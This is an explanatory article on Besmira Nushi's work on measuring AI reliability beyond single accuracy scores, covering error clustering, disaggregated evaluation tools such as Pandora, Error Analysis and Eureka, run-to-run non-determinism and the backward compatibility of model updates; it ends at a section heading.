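# Besmira Nushi on measuring AI reliability beyond a single accuracy score

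## Nushi's argument against the single accuracy score

Besmira Nushi is a computer scientist who studies how AI systems fail and how to measure those failures. She took her first degree in her home country, Albania, and finished a doctorate at ETH Zurich in 2016, according to her Microsoft Research biography. She spent more than seven years at Microsoft Research before moving to the chipmaker Nvidia. The programme for an April 2026 keynote by Nushi (2026) lists her as a senior AI research manager at Nvidia in Zurich, where she leads research on evaluating language models and agents (systems that plan and act on their own).

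AI developers usually support their claims with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Aggregate accuracy is the share of all test cases that a system gets right, so a system that answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly scores 90%. Leaderboards publicly rank models by score. Most models on today's leaderboards are foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that developers use to build many applications. A single score can therefore influence decisions about uses that have little in common with each other or with the test.

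Nushi does not dispute that such scores measure something. She objects to letting one of them stand for a system's reliability. Her argument has built up since 2018 through talks, posts and papers, most of the papers joint work, and it rests on four premises:

1. Errors cluster. A system may fail often on some kinds of input and almost never on others.
2. An average over all inputs hides the clusters.
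3. People who rely on a system need to know when it will fail, because they have to decide when to overrule it.
4. Answers change between runs and between versions, so a score describes one version on one occasion.

Nushi therefore calls on evaluators to report how often a system errs and under which conditions, and to keep an open record of the test so that outsiders can check and repeat it.

### What an average hides

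A given system's errors may or may not cluster, but an average accuracy score conceals any clusters that exist. In *Towards Accountable AI*, which introduced a set of failure-analysis tools called Pandora, Nushi, Kamar and Horvitz (2018) gave the example of a medical system that is 95% accurate. They wrote that people can experience such a system as highly unreliable if most of its errors fall on patients from an under-represented population group.

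They gave no group sizes, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose a system diagnoses 1,000 patients, 100 of them from the under-represented group, and gets 50 diagnoses wrong. The table compares a system whose errors are concentrated in that group with one whose errors are spread evenly across all patients.

| Invented example | Clustered errors | Even errors |
|---|---|---|
| Errors among the group's 100 patients | 40 (40%) | 5 (5%) |
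| Errors among the other 900 patients | 10 (1.1%) | 45 (5%) |
| Aggregate accuracy | 95% | 95% |

Under the first system, a patient from that group is about 36 times as likely to be misdiagnosed as a patient outside the group. A hospital could not tell from the 95% accuracy score which of the two systems it had bought.

This is because aggregate accuracy is an average of each group's accuracy, weighted by the group's share of the test. For the clustered system, it is 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 98.9% = 95%. The smaller a group's share, the worse its results can be for the same overall score. If the group had contained only 50 patients, the system could have misdiagnosed all of them and still scored 95%. The weighting also affects which fixes look worthwhile. A developer who removed the 10 errors among the other 900 patients would raise the score to 96% and could report progress, even though the group's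 error rate would still be 40%.

A careful evaluator might think to check the patient group in this example, but other groups are harder to guess. Nushi described one in December 2019 on a Microsoft Research podcast, *Adaptive systems, machine learning and collaborative AI with Dr. Besmira Nushi* (2019). She and her colleagues had examined software that infers a person's gender from a photograph. Models trained only on pictures of celebrities had a much higher error rate for women who had short hair, wore no eye makeup and were not smiling. Identifying this group required the combination of features, and Nushi said she would never have thought to look for it. A second model, simple enough for people to read, had found it by sorting through the results for each photograph. That search is possible only if the evaluator keeps those individual results, and Nushi's group was asking engineers at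 Microsoft to provide them with the final average.

### Errors that people can predict

Greater accuracy alone may not solve these problems. In the same podcast, Nushi said that developers had so far optimized AI for performance "when the AI is designed to play alone in the field". In medicine and other high-stakes work, a person often reviews the system's output and makes the final decision, so the important measure is how well the two perform together. She named other properties to measure besides accuracy, including interpretability (whether people can understand how the system reaches a prediction) and "predictability of errors" (whether the user can tell when the system is likely to be wrong, and so step in at the right moment).

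Suppose the invented hospital also has a clinician who is right 90% of the time, less often than either system, and has time to decide 100 of the 1,000 cases without the machine. With the clustered system, the clinician takes the 100 patients in the weak group and gets 90 right. The system gets 890 of the other 900 right, so the team reaches 98%. With the even system, whichever 100 cases the clinician takes, the team can expect about 90 correct answers from the clinician and 855 from the machine, or 94.5%, slightly worse than the machine alone.

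A less accurate system can even produce a more accurate team. A third system that made 60 errors, 50 of them in the weak group, would score only 94% by itself. Paired with the same clinician, it would again reach 98%, compared with 95% for the team using the even system. These results depend on the clinician knowing where the weak group is and being better than the machine there. Concentrating errors in one group wrongs those patients while nobody knows about it, but it also makes the errors easy to catch once somebody does.

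Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, studied this effect with human participants. They examined two properties of a system's error boundary, the line between the inputs it handles correctly and those it gets wrong. Parsimony is how simple the boundary is to describe, and stochasticity is how far errors inside the described region are a matter of chance. (In the hospital example, the boundary is simple to describe because it involves one patient group, but it is stochastic because the system is still right about 60% of the time for that group.) The experiments showed that both properties, along with the number of features that describe each case, affect people's understanding of what a system can do and therefore the team's performance. These results support the idea that some errors are easier to work around than others, but there is little research on this. In July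 2026, *Navigating AI Errors*, a paper from a human-factors conference, still described comparisons between different patterns of AI error as scarce.

Nushi said on Microsoft Research's podcast that developers face a trade-off between the model that is most accurate by itself and the more predictable one that makes the best partner, and that they often cannot see this trade-off. She suggested two stages at which they could make it visible. Developers normally train many candidate models with different settings and keep the most accurate, and they could score the candidates on predictability as well. They could also include predictability in training, by adding a term for it to the loss function (the quantity that training minimizes) or by setting a limit that no acceptable model may cross. She recommended doing both.

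Nushi hoped that within about five years developers would be able "to make the right promises to the user", though she did not expect this work to solve general intelligence. At the time, she said, they could not properly specify how a system would perform. She had in mind a report in plain numbers, showing for example that a system was 90% accurate for one group of people but 50% accurate for someone standing in a particular pose, and so should not be used in that pose. Such a promise is narrower than a single accuracy score, and a user can act on it.

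A clinician who has learned where a system errs can use that knowledge only as long as it stays true. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, pointed out that an update can raise a system's accuracy and still hurt the team, because the new version behaves in ways that clash with what users have learned to expect. Even a single version can give different answers when a test is repeated. In posts on Bluesky, Nushi (2025) complained that developers were publishing scores from tests of about 30 questions without error bars, although results varied a lot between repeats. The demand for an open record arises because a score can depend on the version, the run and the test code, and a reader who knows none of these cannot tell what the score describes.

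### The case for one number

One objection to Nushi's argument is that a company choosing among twenty models cannot study twenty failure profiles, each divided into dozens of conditions. If it tried, it would end up weighing the conditions against one another, which an average already does. A single comparable number also makes it harder for a seller to advertise only the conditions in which its product performs well.

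Nushi and colleagues had conceded much of this in 2018. They wrote that summary measures are useful for understanding performance broadly and for comparing systems. They objected only that these measures don't show when and how a system fails. On this reading, the two kinds of report have different uses, and a buyer could shortlist systems by their averages and then study the profiles of the finalists.

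The concession may be too generous, because a benchmark's average reflects the benchmark's own mix of cases. Suppose half the patients at a second hospital belong to the weak group. There the clustered system would be right about 79% of the time, while the system with even errors would stay at 95%, even though their published scores are the same. A buyer can work out the average for its own patients from the profile, which cannot be recovered from the published average. Producing a profile takes more work, since somebody must decide which groups to report and collect enough cases in each.

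Average scores also help least when models perform similarly. In *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, a lecture from a course on training language models, Lambert recalls the week in February 2026 when Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex both came out. Their headline scores differed so little that they didn't show which model to use. Lambert says the differences became clear through experience of using the models, in how they fitted into products and behaved over long tasks. This counts against relying on a single score, but it doesn't quite support Nushi's argument, because a finer breakdown of the same benchmarks might not have shown those differences.

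### From components to foundation models

The 2018 paper dealt with systems made of several trained components whose inputs and outputs a person could inspect. In *Evaluation and Understanding of Foundation Models*, a talk for the first Microsoft Research Forum in January 2024, Nushi explained why foundation models are harder to evaluate. Long, open-ended answers are hard to grade in large numbers. Newly emerging abilities often have no benchmark, so researchers have to write one from scratch. Existing benchmarks may be saturated, with most models already near the maximum score, or contaminated, with test material in the models' training data.

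An accuracy score would not show some of the failures she reported. She and her colleagues had tested several image generators to see whom they depicted in various occupations, and in some cases certain demographic groups made up 0% of the pictures. No single picture of an engineer is a wrong answer, so the fault appears only when someone compares the makeup of many pictures with that of the real workforce.

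The talk also criticized scores more sharply than the 2018 paper, which had objected to what a summary score leaves out. Nushi said that factors such as the wording of the prompt and updates to the model "may be just as important as the quality of the model" under test. That puts the score itself in doubt, because two laboratories that phrase the same questions differently, or test the same model a month apart, could publish different scores for it. The earlier concession that summary scores are good for broad comparison would then hold only where the evaluators had used the same prompts and recorded which version they tested. Nushi presented the importance of these factors as a possibility, and the talk gave no figures for how much a change of wording or an update changes a score.

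## Breaking errors down by condition

Disaggregated evaluation means reporting a system's performance separately for different kinds of input or test conditions. The invented hospital would get one accuracy figure for its under-represented patients and another for everyone else. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) describes the practice as a reporting standard in machine learning. Nushi did not invent it, but she and her colleagues have worked on the harder problem of finding the groups that should have their own figure.

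### Pandora and the captioning system

Nushi and colleagues tried out Pandora, their 2018 set of failure-analysis tools, on a system that writes captions for photographs. The system had three trained components:

1. A visual detector listed words for the contents of the image, each with a confidence score. It could choose only from the 1,000 words most common in the training captions.
2. A language model wrote the 500 likeliest captions from those words, without access to the image.
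3. A reranker compared the captions with the image and picked the best match.

The researchers ran the system on 1,000 photographs and asked crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, whether each caption would be a satisfactory description for a visually impaired user. The workers accepted 57.8% of the captions. To see how the failures were distributed, the researchers grouped photographs containing similar objects into 30 topic clusters. The workers found 80.0% of captions satisfactory in the baseball cluster and 45.5% in a cluster labelled "man", where the other common objects were phones, ties and hats.

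For each cluster, Pandora then trained a decision tree, a branching series of simple questions that predicts whether people would accept the caption. A person can read any path as a description of when the system fails. In the kitchen cluster, one path led to pictures of somebody standing. The researchers looked at those pictures and found that people preferred captions that named a kitchen activity, such as cooking.

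Some of the trees, called content views, used what was in the picture to describe when the system failed. The others, called component views, used the quality or confidence of each component's output to describe how the system failed. One component view showed that captions were more likely to fail when the detector's confidence in their words was 0.92 or lower.

For either view, the data could come from crowd workers or from the system itself, and comparing the two sources exposed faults in the detector. Captions were satisfactory for 80.0% of the pictures that crowd workers labeled as baseball, but for only 62.8% of those the detector labeled that way. The detector also reported baseball in pictures that had none. It reported a cat in 20% of the images, although only 3.8% contained one, so at least four in five of its cat detections were false.

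The researchers also measured how well the trees predicted failure. With content features from the crowd, the separate trees classified 75.6% of captions correctly, compared with 59.7% for one general tree covering all the images. The general tree had learned very little, since always guessing "satisfactory" would have been right 57.8% of the time. But guessing is also easier within a cluster, as the table shows for five of them.

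| Cluster | Satisfactory captions | Accuracy of always guessing the commoner outcome | Accuracy of the cluster's own tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball | 80.0% | 80.0% | 90.0% |
| Snowboard | 75.0% | 75.0% | 95.0% |
| Trains | 77.4% | 77.4% | 77.5% |
| Kitchen | 58.6% | 58.6% | 76.7% |
| Man | 45.5% | 54.5% | 67.5% |

The tree helped a lot with snowboarding and not at all with trains. Across the ten clusters whose results the paper prints, guessing would be right 71% of the time on a simple average, and the trees were right 81%. Much of the advantage over the general tree therefore seems to come from the topic's own success rate. The clusters averaged only 33 images, so the individual figures are rough.

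Component views depended less on the topic. A single tree using crowd judgements of the components reached 71.1%, close to the 74.7% of the separate trees. Trees built from the system's own signals did at least as well as those built from crowd data, which suggests a system could learn to flag its own likely failures as it runs.

### From a terrain to a toolkit

On Microsoft Research's podcast in 2019, Nushi described Error Terrain Analysis, a tool she was developing with Ece Kamar and others at the company. The "terrain of failure" was her term for how the error rate rises and falls across the data. The terrain is flat where examples are easy to classify and hilly where they are more diverse. The women misjudged by the gender-recognition software were on one of the hills. Engineers could use the tool to start from an overview and work down to single examples.

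An open-source toolkit, Error Analysis, followed in February 2021. In *Responsible Machine Learning with Error Analysis* (2021), Nushi demonstrated it on a small model that uses census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. The model's predictions were wrong for 23.65% of people.

The toolkit has two ways of locating those errors. In the heatmap, the user picks one or two features and the tool draws a grid, shading cells with more errors a darker red. The census heatmap showed error rates of up to 83% among people with more education, and higher rates for men than for women. A heatmap is useful only to someone who already suspects the right features. The error tree finds features automatically, by repeatedly splitting the data on whichever feature best separates the model's errors from its correct predictions. It found a cohort (a subgroup of the test data defined by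 shared features) with an error rate of 96.77%. These people were married, had capital gains above $4,401 and had more than 12 years of education.

For each cohort the tree displays the number of cases and two measures that are easy to confuse, which Microsoft's *Assess errors in machine learning models* defines as follows:

- Error rate is the share of the cohort's cases that the model gets wrong.
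- Error coverage is the share of all the model's errors that fall in the cohort.

In the hospital with clustered errors, the weak group has an error rate of 40% and an error coverage of 80%, because it accounts for 40 of the 50 errors. A cohort of one misdiagnosed patient would have an error rate of 100% but a coverage of 2%, so a developer who sorted cohorts by error rate alone would start with that patient.

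*Not All Irregularity Is Equal* (2026), a study of software that inflects Japanese verbs, uses a related measure that divides a group's share of the errors by its share of the data. For the hospital's weak group this gives 80% / 10% = 8, which is also the group's error rate divided by the overall rate (40% / 5%). The study's two systems were each about 98% accurate on their main run, and their errors clustered in rare subclasses of verbs.

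Developers who find a cohort with a high error rate still have to work out why the model fails there. In the census example, the toolkit's data explorer showed that relatively few people in the records had more than 12 years of education, and that most of those who did earned over $50,000, unlike the rest of the population. A model that tends to predict low incomes would make most of its mistakes in a group like this.

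### Small groups and chance

The text of Nushi's post doesn't give the size of the cohort with the 96.77% error rate. Thirty errors among 31 people would produce that rate, as would 300 among 310. Even with 31 people, chance would be an unlikely explanation. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true error rates reasonably compatible with the result, would run from about 84% to 99%, far above the overall rate. The cohort's size matters more for deciding what to fix. If the test had covered 10,000 people, the model would have made 2,365 errors, and a cohort with 30 of them would account for 1.3%.

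Less extreme results deserve more suspicion, because a search looks at many groups and picks out the worst. Suppose a system has no weak spots and errs at random on 10% of cases, and an evaluator splits 1,000 cases into 50 groups of 20. On average, about two groups will have an error rate of 25% or more by luck, and the chance of at least one such group is 89%. An ordinary confidence interval for the worst group would not correct for this, because it is calculated from that group alone.

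To check whether a group's high error rate is due to chance, the evaluator can search for bad groups in half of the cases and then measure their error rates in the other half. A group that looked bad by luck will usually fall back towards 10%, while a real weak spot will persist.

Software can also exclude the smallest groups. According to Microsoft's *Use the Responsible AI dashboard in Azure Machine Learning studio*, users can set a minimum number of cases for each final branch of the error tree. *meval* (2025), a statistical toolbox, has a similar minimum and limits how many attributes a user may combine. It also attaches a confidence interval to every result. But a minimum size removes small minorities from the report, and the system may serve those people worst.

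*A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026), a paper on medical AI, found in simulations that statistical power (the chance of detecting a real difference) dropped sharply as the groups became more specific. One standard kind of interval was also too narrow, so it missed the true value more often than it should have.

An audit of a content-moderation system shows how hard it is to draw conclusions from a small group. *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (2026) compared how often the system wrongly flagged harmless items in different languages. The rate was 7.97 points higher for items with no identifiable language (two of 12) than for English ones (four of 46). One fewer wrong flag among the 12 would have erased the gap. The interval for the group of 12 ran from 5% to 45%, and the comparison had a power of only about 11%. The audit concluded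 that the gap did not meet its criteria for a real difference. With so little power, though, this result is very weak evidence that the system treats the languages equally. The auditors could not add more items because the test set was fixed.

*Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* recommends defining subgroups before the test, based on the decision at stake, not the data. This prevents an evaluator from searching for a group with poor results and then presenting it as a finding. A strict version of the rule would also have prevented the discovery about short-haired women, which came from searching the results. An evaluator can still search if they report the groups chosen in advance and treat any others they find as suspicions to test on new data.

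### Eureka

Census records come with columns such as age and education, but questions put to a foundation model often have no such labels, so someone has to add them before errors can be broken down by condition. *EUREKA* (Balachandran, Chen and colleagues, September 2024), which Nushi co-wrote, reports this kind of breakdown for 12 models. Eureka is a software framework for running tests, and it came with eight benchmarks chosen to be hard for the models of the time.

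The team broke results down by subcategory (the content of the question) and by experimental condition (how the task was posed). In Kitab, a benchmark in which models list an author's books that meet some constraint, the subcategories included the type of constraint and how well known the author was. One condition was whether the prompt supplied the relevant information or the model had to rely on what it had learned in training. Most models did about equally well on famous authors but differed on obscure ones.

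The team behind Microsoft Research's *Eureka* did not combine its eight benchmarks into one ranking. In a post announcing the project, they compared the models to triathletes with limited training time, who excel at some disciplines and settle for a satisfactory result in others. Two models with similar scores for the same ability could still have different strengths.

One of the examples is weaker than it looks. On a test of geometric reasoning, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 48.7% overall and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 46.2%. Claude was better at judging which shapes lay in front of others, while Gemini was better at judging height, scoring 32.0% to Claude's 28.7%. The published error bars, of 1.0 and 0.3 points, cover only the variation between three runs on the same questions. There were only 100 height questions, which adds a standard error of between 4 and 5 points to each score, so Claude might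 have come out ahead on height too with a different set of 100.

The results on toxicity detection rest on more data. The team gave the models 8,960 statements about 13 groups of people and asked them to label each one toxic or neutral. GPT-4o was right 86.1% of the time overall but only 75% of the time for statements about Jewish people. Almost all the models had a gap of more than 10 points for that group. If the groups were of roughly equal size, each had about 690 statements, and the 95% margin of error for the 75% figure is about 3 points. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain GPT-4o's gap. Newer models have since replaced these 2024 models, so the figures don't show how current models perform.

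The Claude models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B had larger gaps, with accuracy often differing between groups by more than 20 points, partly because they refused to label many statements. Refusing to label a statement and labelling a hateful one neutral both lower the score, but they need different fixes. Yang and Hou (2026), in *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail*, propose recording separately whether a model gave an answer that a grader could evaluate and whether that answer was correct. This would add a breakdown by type of reply to Eureka's breakdown by type of question.

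### Physics and the other sciences

A breakdown can also change what a high score seems to prove. GPQA is a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology, written by experts. In 2025, developers often cited GPQA scores as evidence that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, had improved at more than mathematics and programming. *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (Balachandran, Chen et al., 2025), which Nushi also co-authored, split the results by subject. The three best models scored between 76% and 78% overall, but every reasoning model did better in physics than in the other two sciences, by more than 25%. The models wrote longer answers to the chemistry questions and still got more of them wrong.

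On Bluesky that April, Nushi (2025) wrote that improvements on GPQA were "driven by Physics". The paper suggests that many physics problems break down into simple mathematical steps, while chemistry and biology may depend more on specialist knowledge. If so, GPQA scores from that period were a weaker measure of general scientific reasoning than they seemed, because the models were strongest in the subject closest to mathematics.

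The test had 86 questions in physics, 93 in chemistry and only 19 in biology. A gap of 25 percentage points between physics and chemistry is more than three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The biology result is much less certain. A model that answered 12 of the 19 questions correctly would score 63%, with a confidence interval from 41% to 81%.

The questions also had no difficulty ratings, as the study points out, so the physics questions may have been easier. A high score in physics does not by itself show that the improvement came from physics. Showing that would require comparing older and newer models within each subject, but the figures in the paper's text are for the reasoning models' lead in physics, not for how much each subject improved.

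### Choosing the categories

An error tree can split the data only on features that somebody has recorded. If nobody had noted whether the women in the photographs wore makeup, no search could have linked the errors to makeup. The subject of a question or the length of a prompt is easy to record, but categories that describe why an answer went wrong are much less dependable.

*Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) tested such categories on reasoning failures in eleven languages. It measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Human and AI raters largely agreed with the study's automated checker on whether an answer was correct (0.854 to 0.932), but much less on whether a failure belonged to the category under study (0.049 to 0.348). Half of the failures fitted more than one category, so the most common category depended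 on which one the software checked for first. Swapping the order of two checks changed the result for eleven of the twelve models. Some apparent reasoning failures came from test items whose reference answers did not fit the questions.

*FailureScope* (2026) instead derives its categories from the models' behaviour. It uses the results of 18 models on 2,664 tasks to group the tasks into clusters of failures. To test the clusters, the researchers leave one model out and try to predict where it will fail. This is similar to checking a cohort on fresh data, but with a new model instead of new cases. A clinician could use such a cluster only if someone could describe which cases belong to it before the machine answers.

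## Consistency across repeated runs and model updates

Two kinds of change can undermine what a user has learned about where a system fails. A non-deterministic model can give different outcomes for the same input under the same settings. An update can also introduce errors on inputs the old version got right, and backward compatibility is the degree to which the new version avoids this. Determinism and backward compatibility are both separate from correctness. A model that repeats the same wrong answer every time is deterministic, and an update that preserves the few successes of a poor model is fully backward compatible.

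### Three identical runs

In *Eureka*, Balachandran and colleagues drew samples of 130 to 150 questions from four benchmarks and asked a model each question three times, with the same prompt, a fixed random seed and the temperature set to zero. Temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of each next word, and at zero the model should always choose the most likely one. On three of the benchmarks, they graded whole answers as correct or incorrect, and on two of those three they used a separate grade for replies that contained no valid answer. They then counted the questions that did not get the same grade in all three runs.

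They also calculated the entropy of each question's outcomes, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of runs with a given outcome. With three runs, the entropy is 0 bits if all the grades match, 0.918 if only two match, and 1.585 if all three differ.

On a test of geometric reasoning, GPT-4 Turbo's grades differed across repeated runs on 29 of 150 questions, or 19.3%. A two-to-one split has an entropy of 0.918 bits, so if all 29 questions split that way, the average entropy would be 0.193 × 0.918, or about 0.18, which is the reported figure. Nearly all the splits must have been two-to-one, so the entropy adds little to the percentage.

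GPT-4 Turbo's mean score on this test was 30.2%, with a standard error of only 1.74 points across the three runs. The score looks steady because most of the changes in individual answers cancel out. If 29 questions vary independently, the number of answers that change from wrong to right in a given run roughly matches the number that change from right to wrong, and the total number correct typically shifts by about three. On a test ten times as long, the standard error would fall to about a third of its current size, but about 290 questions would still vary.

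The table compares several models on this test and two others, MMMU and IFEval. MMMU consists of college-level questions about images, and IFEval tests whether a reply follows every instruction in the prompt.

| Test | Model | Questions with differing grades | Mean score | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric reasoning | GPT-4 Turbo | 19.3% | 30.2% | 1.74 |
| Geometric reasoning | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.0% | 43.3% | 0.00 |
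| MMMU | GPT-4 Turbo | 10.7% | 59.8% | 0.38 |
| MMMU | Claude 3 Opus | 5.3% | 46.9% | 1.68 |
| IFEval | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.0% | 78.2% | 0.44 |
| IFEval | Claude 3 Opus | 2.0% | 81.8% | 0.44 |

On IFEval, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus had the same standard error, although Gemini's grades differed between runs on seven times as many questions. On MMMU, GPT-4 Turbo's results changed more often than Claude 3 Opus's, but its standard error was smaller. Measuring how often a repeated question will get a different result therefore requires keeping the results for each question.

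Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results make it hard to treat consistency as good in itself. Its grades on geometric reasoning never varied, so it got the same 65 questions right and the same 85 wrong each time. A user could learn which questions not to give it. But a user who checked an answer by asking again would get no warning, whereas GPT-4 Turbo's changing answers would at least sometimes raise suspicion. The measure also compares grades rather than answers, so a model that gave three different wrong answers to a question would count as consistent on it.

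Steadiness on one test doesn't carry over to the next, either. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's grades differed on 6.7% of the MMMU questions.

### Why identical runs differ

At temperature zero, a model should give the same output whenever it receives the same prompt. When it doesn't, rounding may be the cause. Computers store decimal numbers to a limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the total. When two candidate words are almost tied, that difference can determine which one the model chooses, and everything it writes afterwards builds on that word. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, list several ways the arithmetic can change, including how many other requests a server is processing at the same moment, which a user can't control.

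Balachandran and colleagues also suspected two other causes of the variation: differences in hardware and a design called mixture of experts, in which a model sends each piece of text through only some of its parts. Llama 3 70B, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral Large, which do not use this design, were almost perfectly deterministic. This suggests the design may play a role, but Llama 3.1 405B doesn't use it either, and its grades differed on 3.3% of the IFEval questions. The companies behind the GPT, Claude and Gemini models had not confirmed how they built them, so the comparison could not establish whether the design causes variation.

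The grader can also cause variation. In another part of *Eureka*, the toxicity scores for Mistral Large's writing changed between runs although the model was nearly deterministic. The researchers traced the changes to GPT-4, which had assigned the scores. They therefore left tasks with AI graders out of the repeated-run experiment.

### Five attempts at the same question

Small differences between runs can grow more in the long answers of reasoning models. Balachandran and colleagues ran every test five times in their April 2025 study of these models, *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks*. They compared five reasoning models with four conventional ones on eight tasks, including competition mathematics, calendar planning, mazes and two classic computer science problems. In 3SAT, the model must decide whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. In the travelling salesman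 problem, it must find the shortest route through a set of points.

Cost also varied between runs, which even detailed accuracy figures don't measure. Providers charge by the length of the output, and a model could write far more on one run than on the next, even for questions it always got right. According to a summary of the study by Balachandran, Chen and colleagues, in *Eureka Inference-Time Scaling Insights*, these differences in length could make costs vary by up to 40% for almost all the reasoning models. Nushi wrote on Bluesky that this makes it hard for developers to predict what a workload will cost unless they have records from earlier use.

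The study also scored the five attempts at each question together. Best-of-five counts a question as solved if any attempt is right, and worst-of-five counts it only if all five are. All the models, including the reasoning models, did much better under best-of-five than on a single attempt.

The gap between the best-of-five and worst-of-five scores measures how much a model's success on the same question varies between runs. If a hypothetical model with an 80% average always solves the same 80% of questions, both scores are 80%. If it instead has an 80% chance of solving each question on each run, its best-of-five score is 1 − 0.2⁵, or almost 100%, and its worst-of-five score is 0.8⁵, or 33%.

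Nushi described the best-of-five gains as "untapped potential", since a model that sometimes finds the right answer might learn to find it more often. That hope is reasonable for a travelling salesman route, which a model is unlikely to find by luck, but less so for multiple-choice questions. With four options, blind guessing has a 25% chance of being right on one attempt and a 76% chance of being right at least once in five. Best-of-five scoring also requires a perfect checker with access to the answers. A company that runs a model unattended has no such checker, so worst-of-five is more relevant to it.

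### Thirty questions

Repeated runs matter most on short tests. The 30-question tests that Nushi criticized for lacking error bars came from AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students that developers use as a benchmark. In her group's experience, AIME results varied a lot even between experiments that each averaged five runs.

The small number of questions alone produces a wide margin of error. For a model that gets 24 of 30 questions right, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 30) = 0.073, or about 7 points. Another model that scores 87% has solved two more questions. Cutting the standard error to 2 points would take about 400 questions.

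As with *Eureka*'s height questions, repeating the test doesn't narrow this 7-point margin. A deterministic model that always solved the same 24 of the 30 problems would score 80% on all five runs, and error bars based on the runs would have zero width. Someone who cares only about those 30 problems can ignore the margin, but developers cite AIME as evidence of general mathematical ability.

### Evidence from newer models

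The models in *Eureka* are now more than two years old, but newer models still have the problem. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 of them on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When a family counted only if the model answered every variant correctly on every run, those five averaged 86%, and the best of them reached 92%.

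Part of that drop is arithmetic, because any stricter rule lowers a score. Four runs of four questions produce 16 answers per family, so a model that was right 97% of the time, with its errors scattered at random, would pass only 61% of families. The actual 86% means that errors clustered, with three or four wrong answers in a typical failed family. Those could come from one variant that the model always missed or from non-determinism, where it missed several variants now and then, and the combined score doesn't distinguish between the two.

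The failure rates also don't apply to easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues were looking for weak spots. They kept an original question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries, and then based the variants on it. Of the wrong answers, 73% involved visual perception. But their result shows that a model can score near 100% and still sometimes fail elementary tasks, which matters to anyone planning to leave a model unsupervised.

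Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton studied agents built on 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They proposed twelve measures of reliability in four groups: consistency, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failure and severity of harm. They ran each task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. One test had 165 general-assistant tasks that required browsing and handling files. The other simulated airline customer service, and they used only 26 of its tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the rest.

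Their measure of outcome consistency is (2p − 1)² for each task, averaged over all tasks, where p is the share of runs that succeed. With five runs, a task scores 1 if all succeed or all fail, 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04 if three succeed. Like the disagreement rate in *Eureka*, this measure gives a perfect score to a model that fails every time.

By this measure, consistency was low for all the models, and small models often matched or beat large ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to approach a task and so vary more. Another possible explanation is that small models fail more tasks outright, which raises their score under this formula. Comparing models only on tasks that both can sometimes solve would help separate the two explanations.

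Across 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains in customer service and almost none on the general tasks. Very high accuracy guarantees high consistency, since a model that succeeds in 95% of all runs can't score below (2 × 0.95 − 1)² = 0.81 for outcome consistency. There is no such guarantee in the middle of the scale, where a model that succeeds half the time could score anything from near 0 to 1.

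### What an update can break

Backward compatibility involves two versions of a model. Bansal and colleagues defined a compatibility score in 2019 as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. Suppose an update raises a system's accuracy from 80 to 85 out of 100 cases but loses 10 of its former successes:

| Invented update | New version right | New version wrong |
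|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 70 | 10 |
| Old version wrong | 15 | 5 |

The compatibility score is 70 / 80, or 87.5%. *Eureka* reports the same changes as progress, the share of all test cases on which the new version does better, and regress, the share on which it does worse. Here progress is 15% and regress is 10%. The accuracy score shows only the net gain of 5 points.

A nearly perfect new version will have a high compatibility score even if all its remaining errors are new. In *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems*, Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues (2020) therefore added a second score, the share of the new version's errors that the old one also made. In the invented update this is 5 / 15, or 33%, so users have had no chance to learn about the other two-thirds of the new version's errors.

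Bansal and colleagues used an online game to test the effect on people. Paid workers judged whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI that was right 80% of the time. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents and accepting wrong advice cost 16. Workers could also pass the object to a perfect checker and earn nothing. Always accepting the advice would earn nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0), so workers could profit only by learning which objects the AI got wrong, for example blue squares.

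Halfway through the 150 rounds, an update raised the AI's accuracy from 80% to 85%. Teams earned more if the update introduced no new kinds of error, but if it did, they earned less than teams whose AI had stayed at 80%. Their results stabilized once the workers had learned the new pattern of errors. Part of the loss therefore came from having to relearn, which would not affect a user who had never learned the old pattern.

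Software can depend on old behaviour too. Srivastava and colleagues describe a company that scans expense receipts and checks the names against a list of known fakes, such as "G00gle" spelled with zeros. If an updated scanner read more text correctly overall but mistook those zeros for letters, it would read the name as "Google" and let the receipt through.

Ordinary retraining does little to prevent such losses. Bansal and colleagues trained classifiers on 200 examples and then trained new ones on 5,000. On one task, predicting deaths in hospital, the new version performed better overall but kept only 40% of the old one's correct predictions. They proposed minimizing L + λD in training instead of the usual loss L. The extra term D applies the loss a second time, but only to cases that the old version got right, and λ sets its weight. In their experiments, developers could recover some compatibility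 with almost no drop in performance, but high compatibility could require a significant drop.

### Regress or noise

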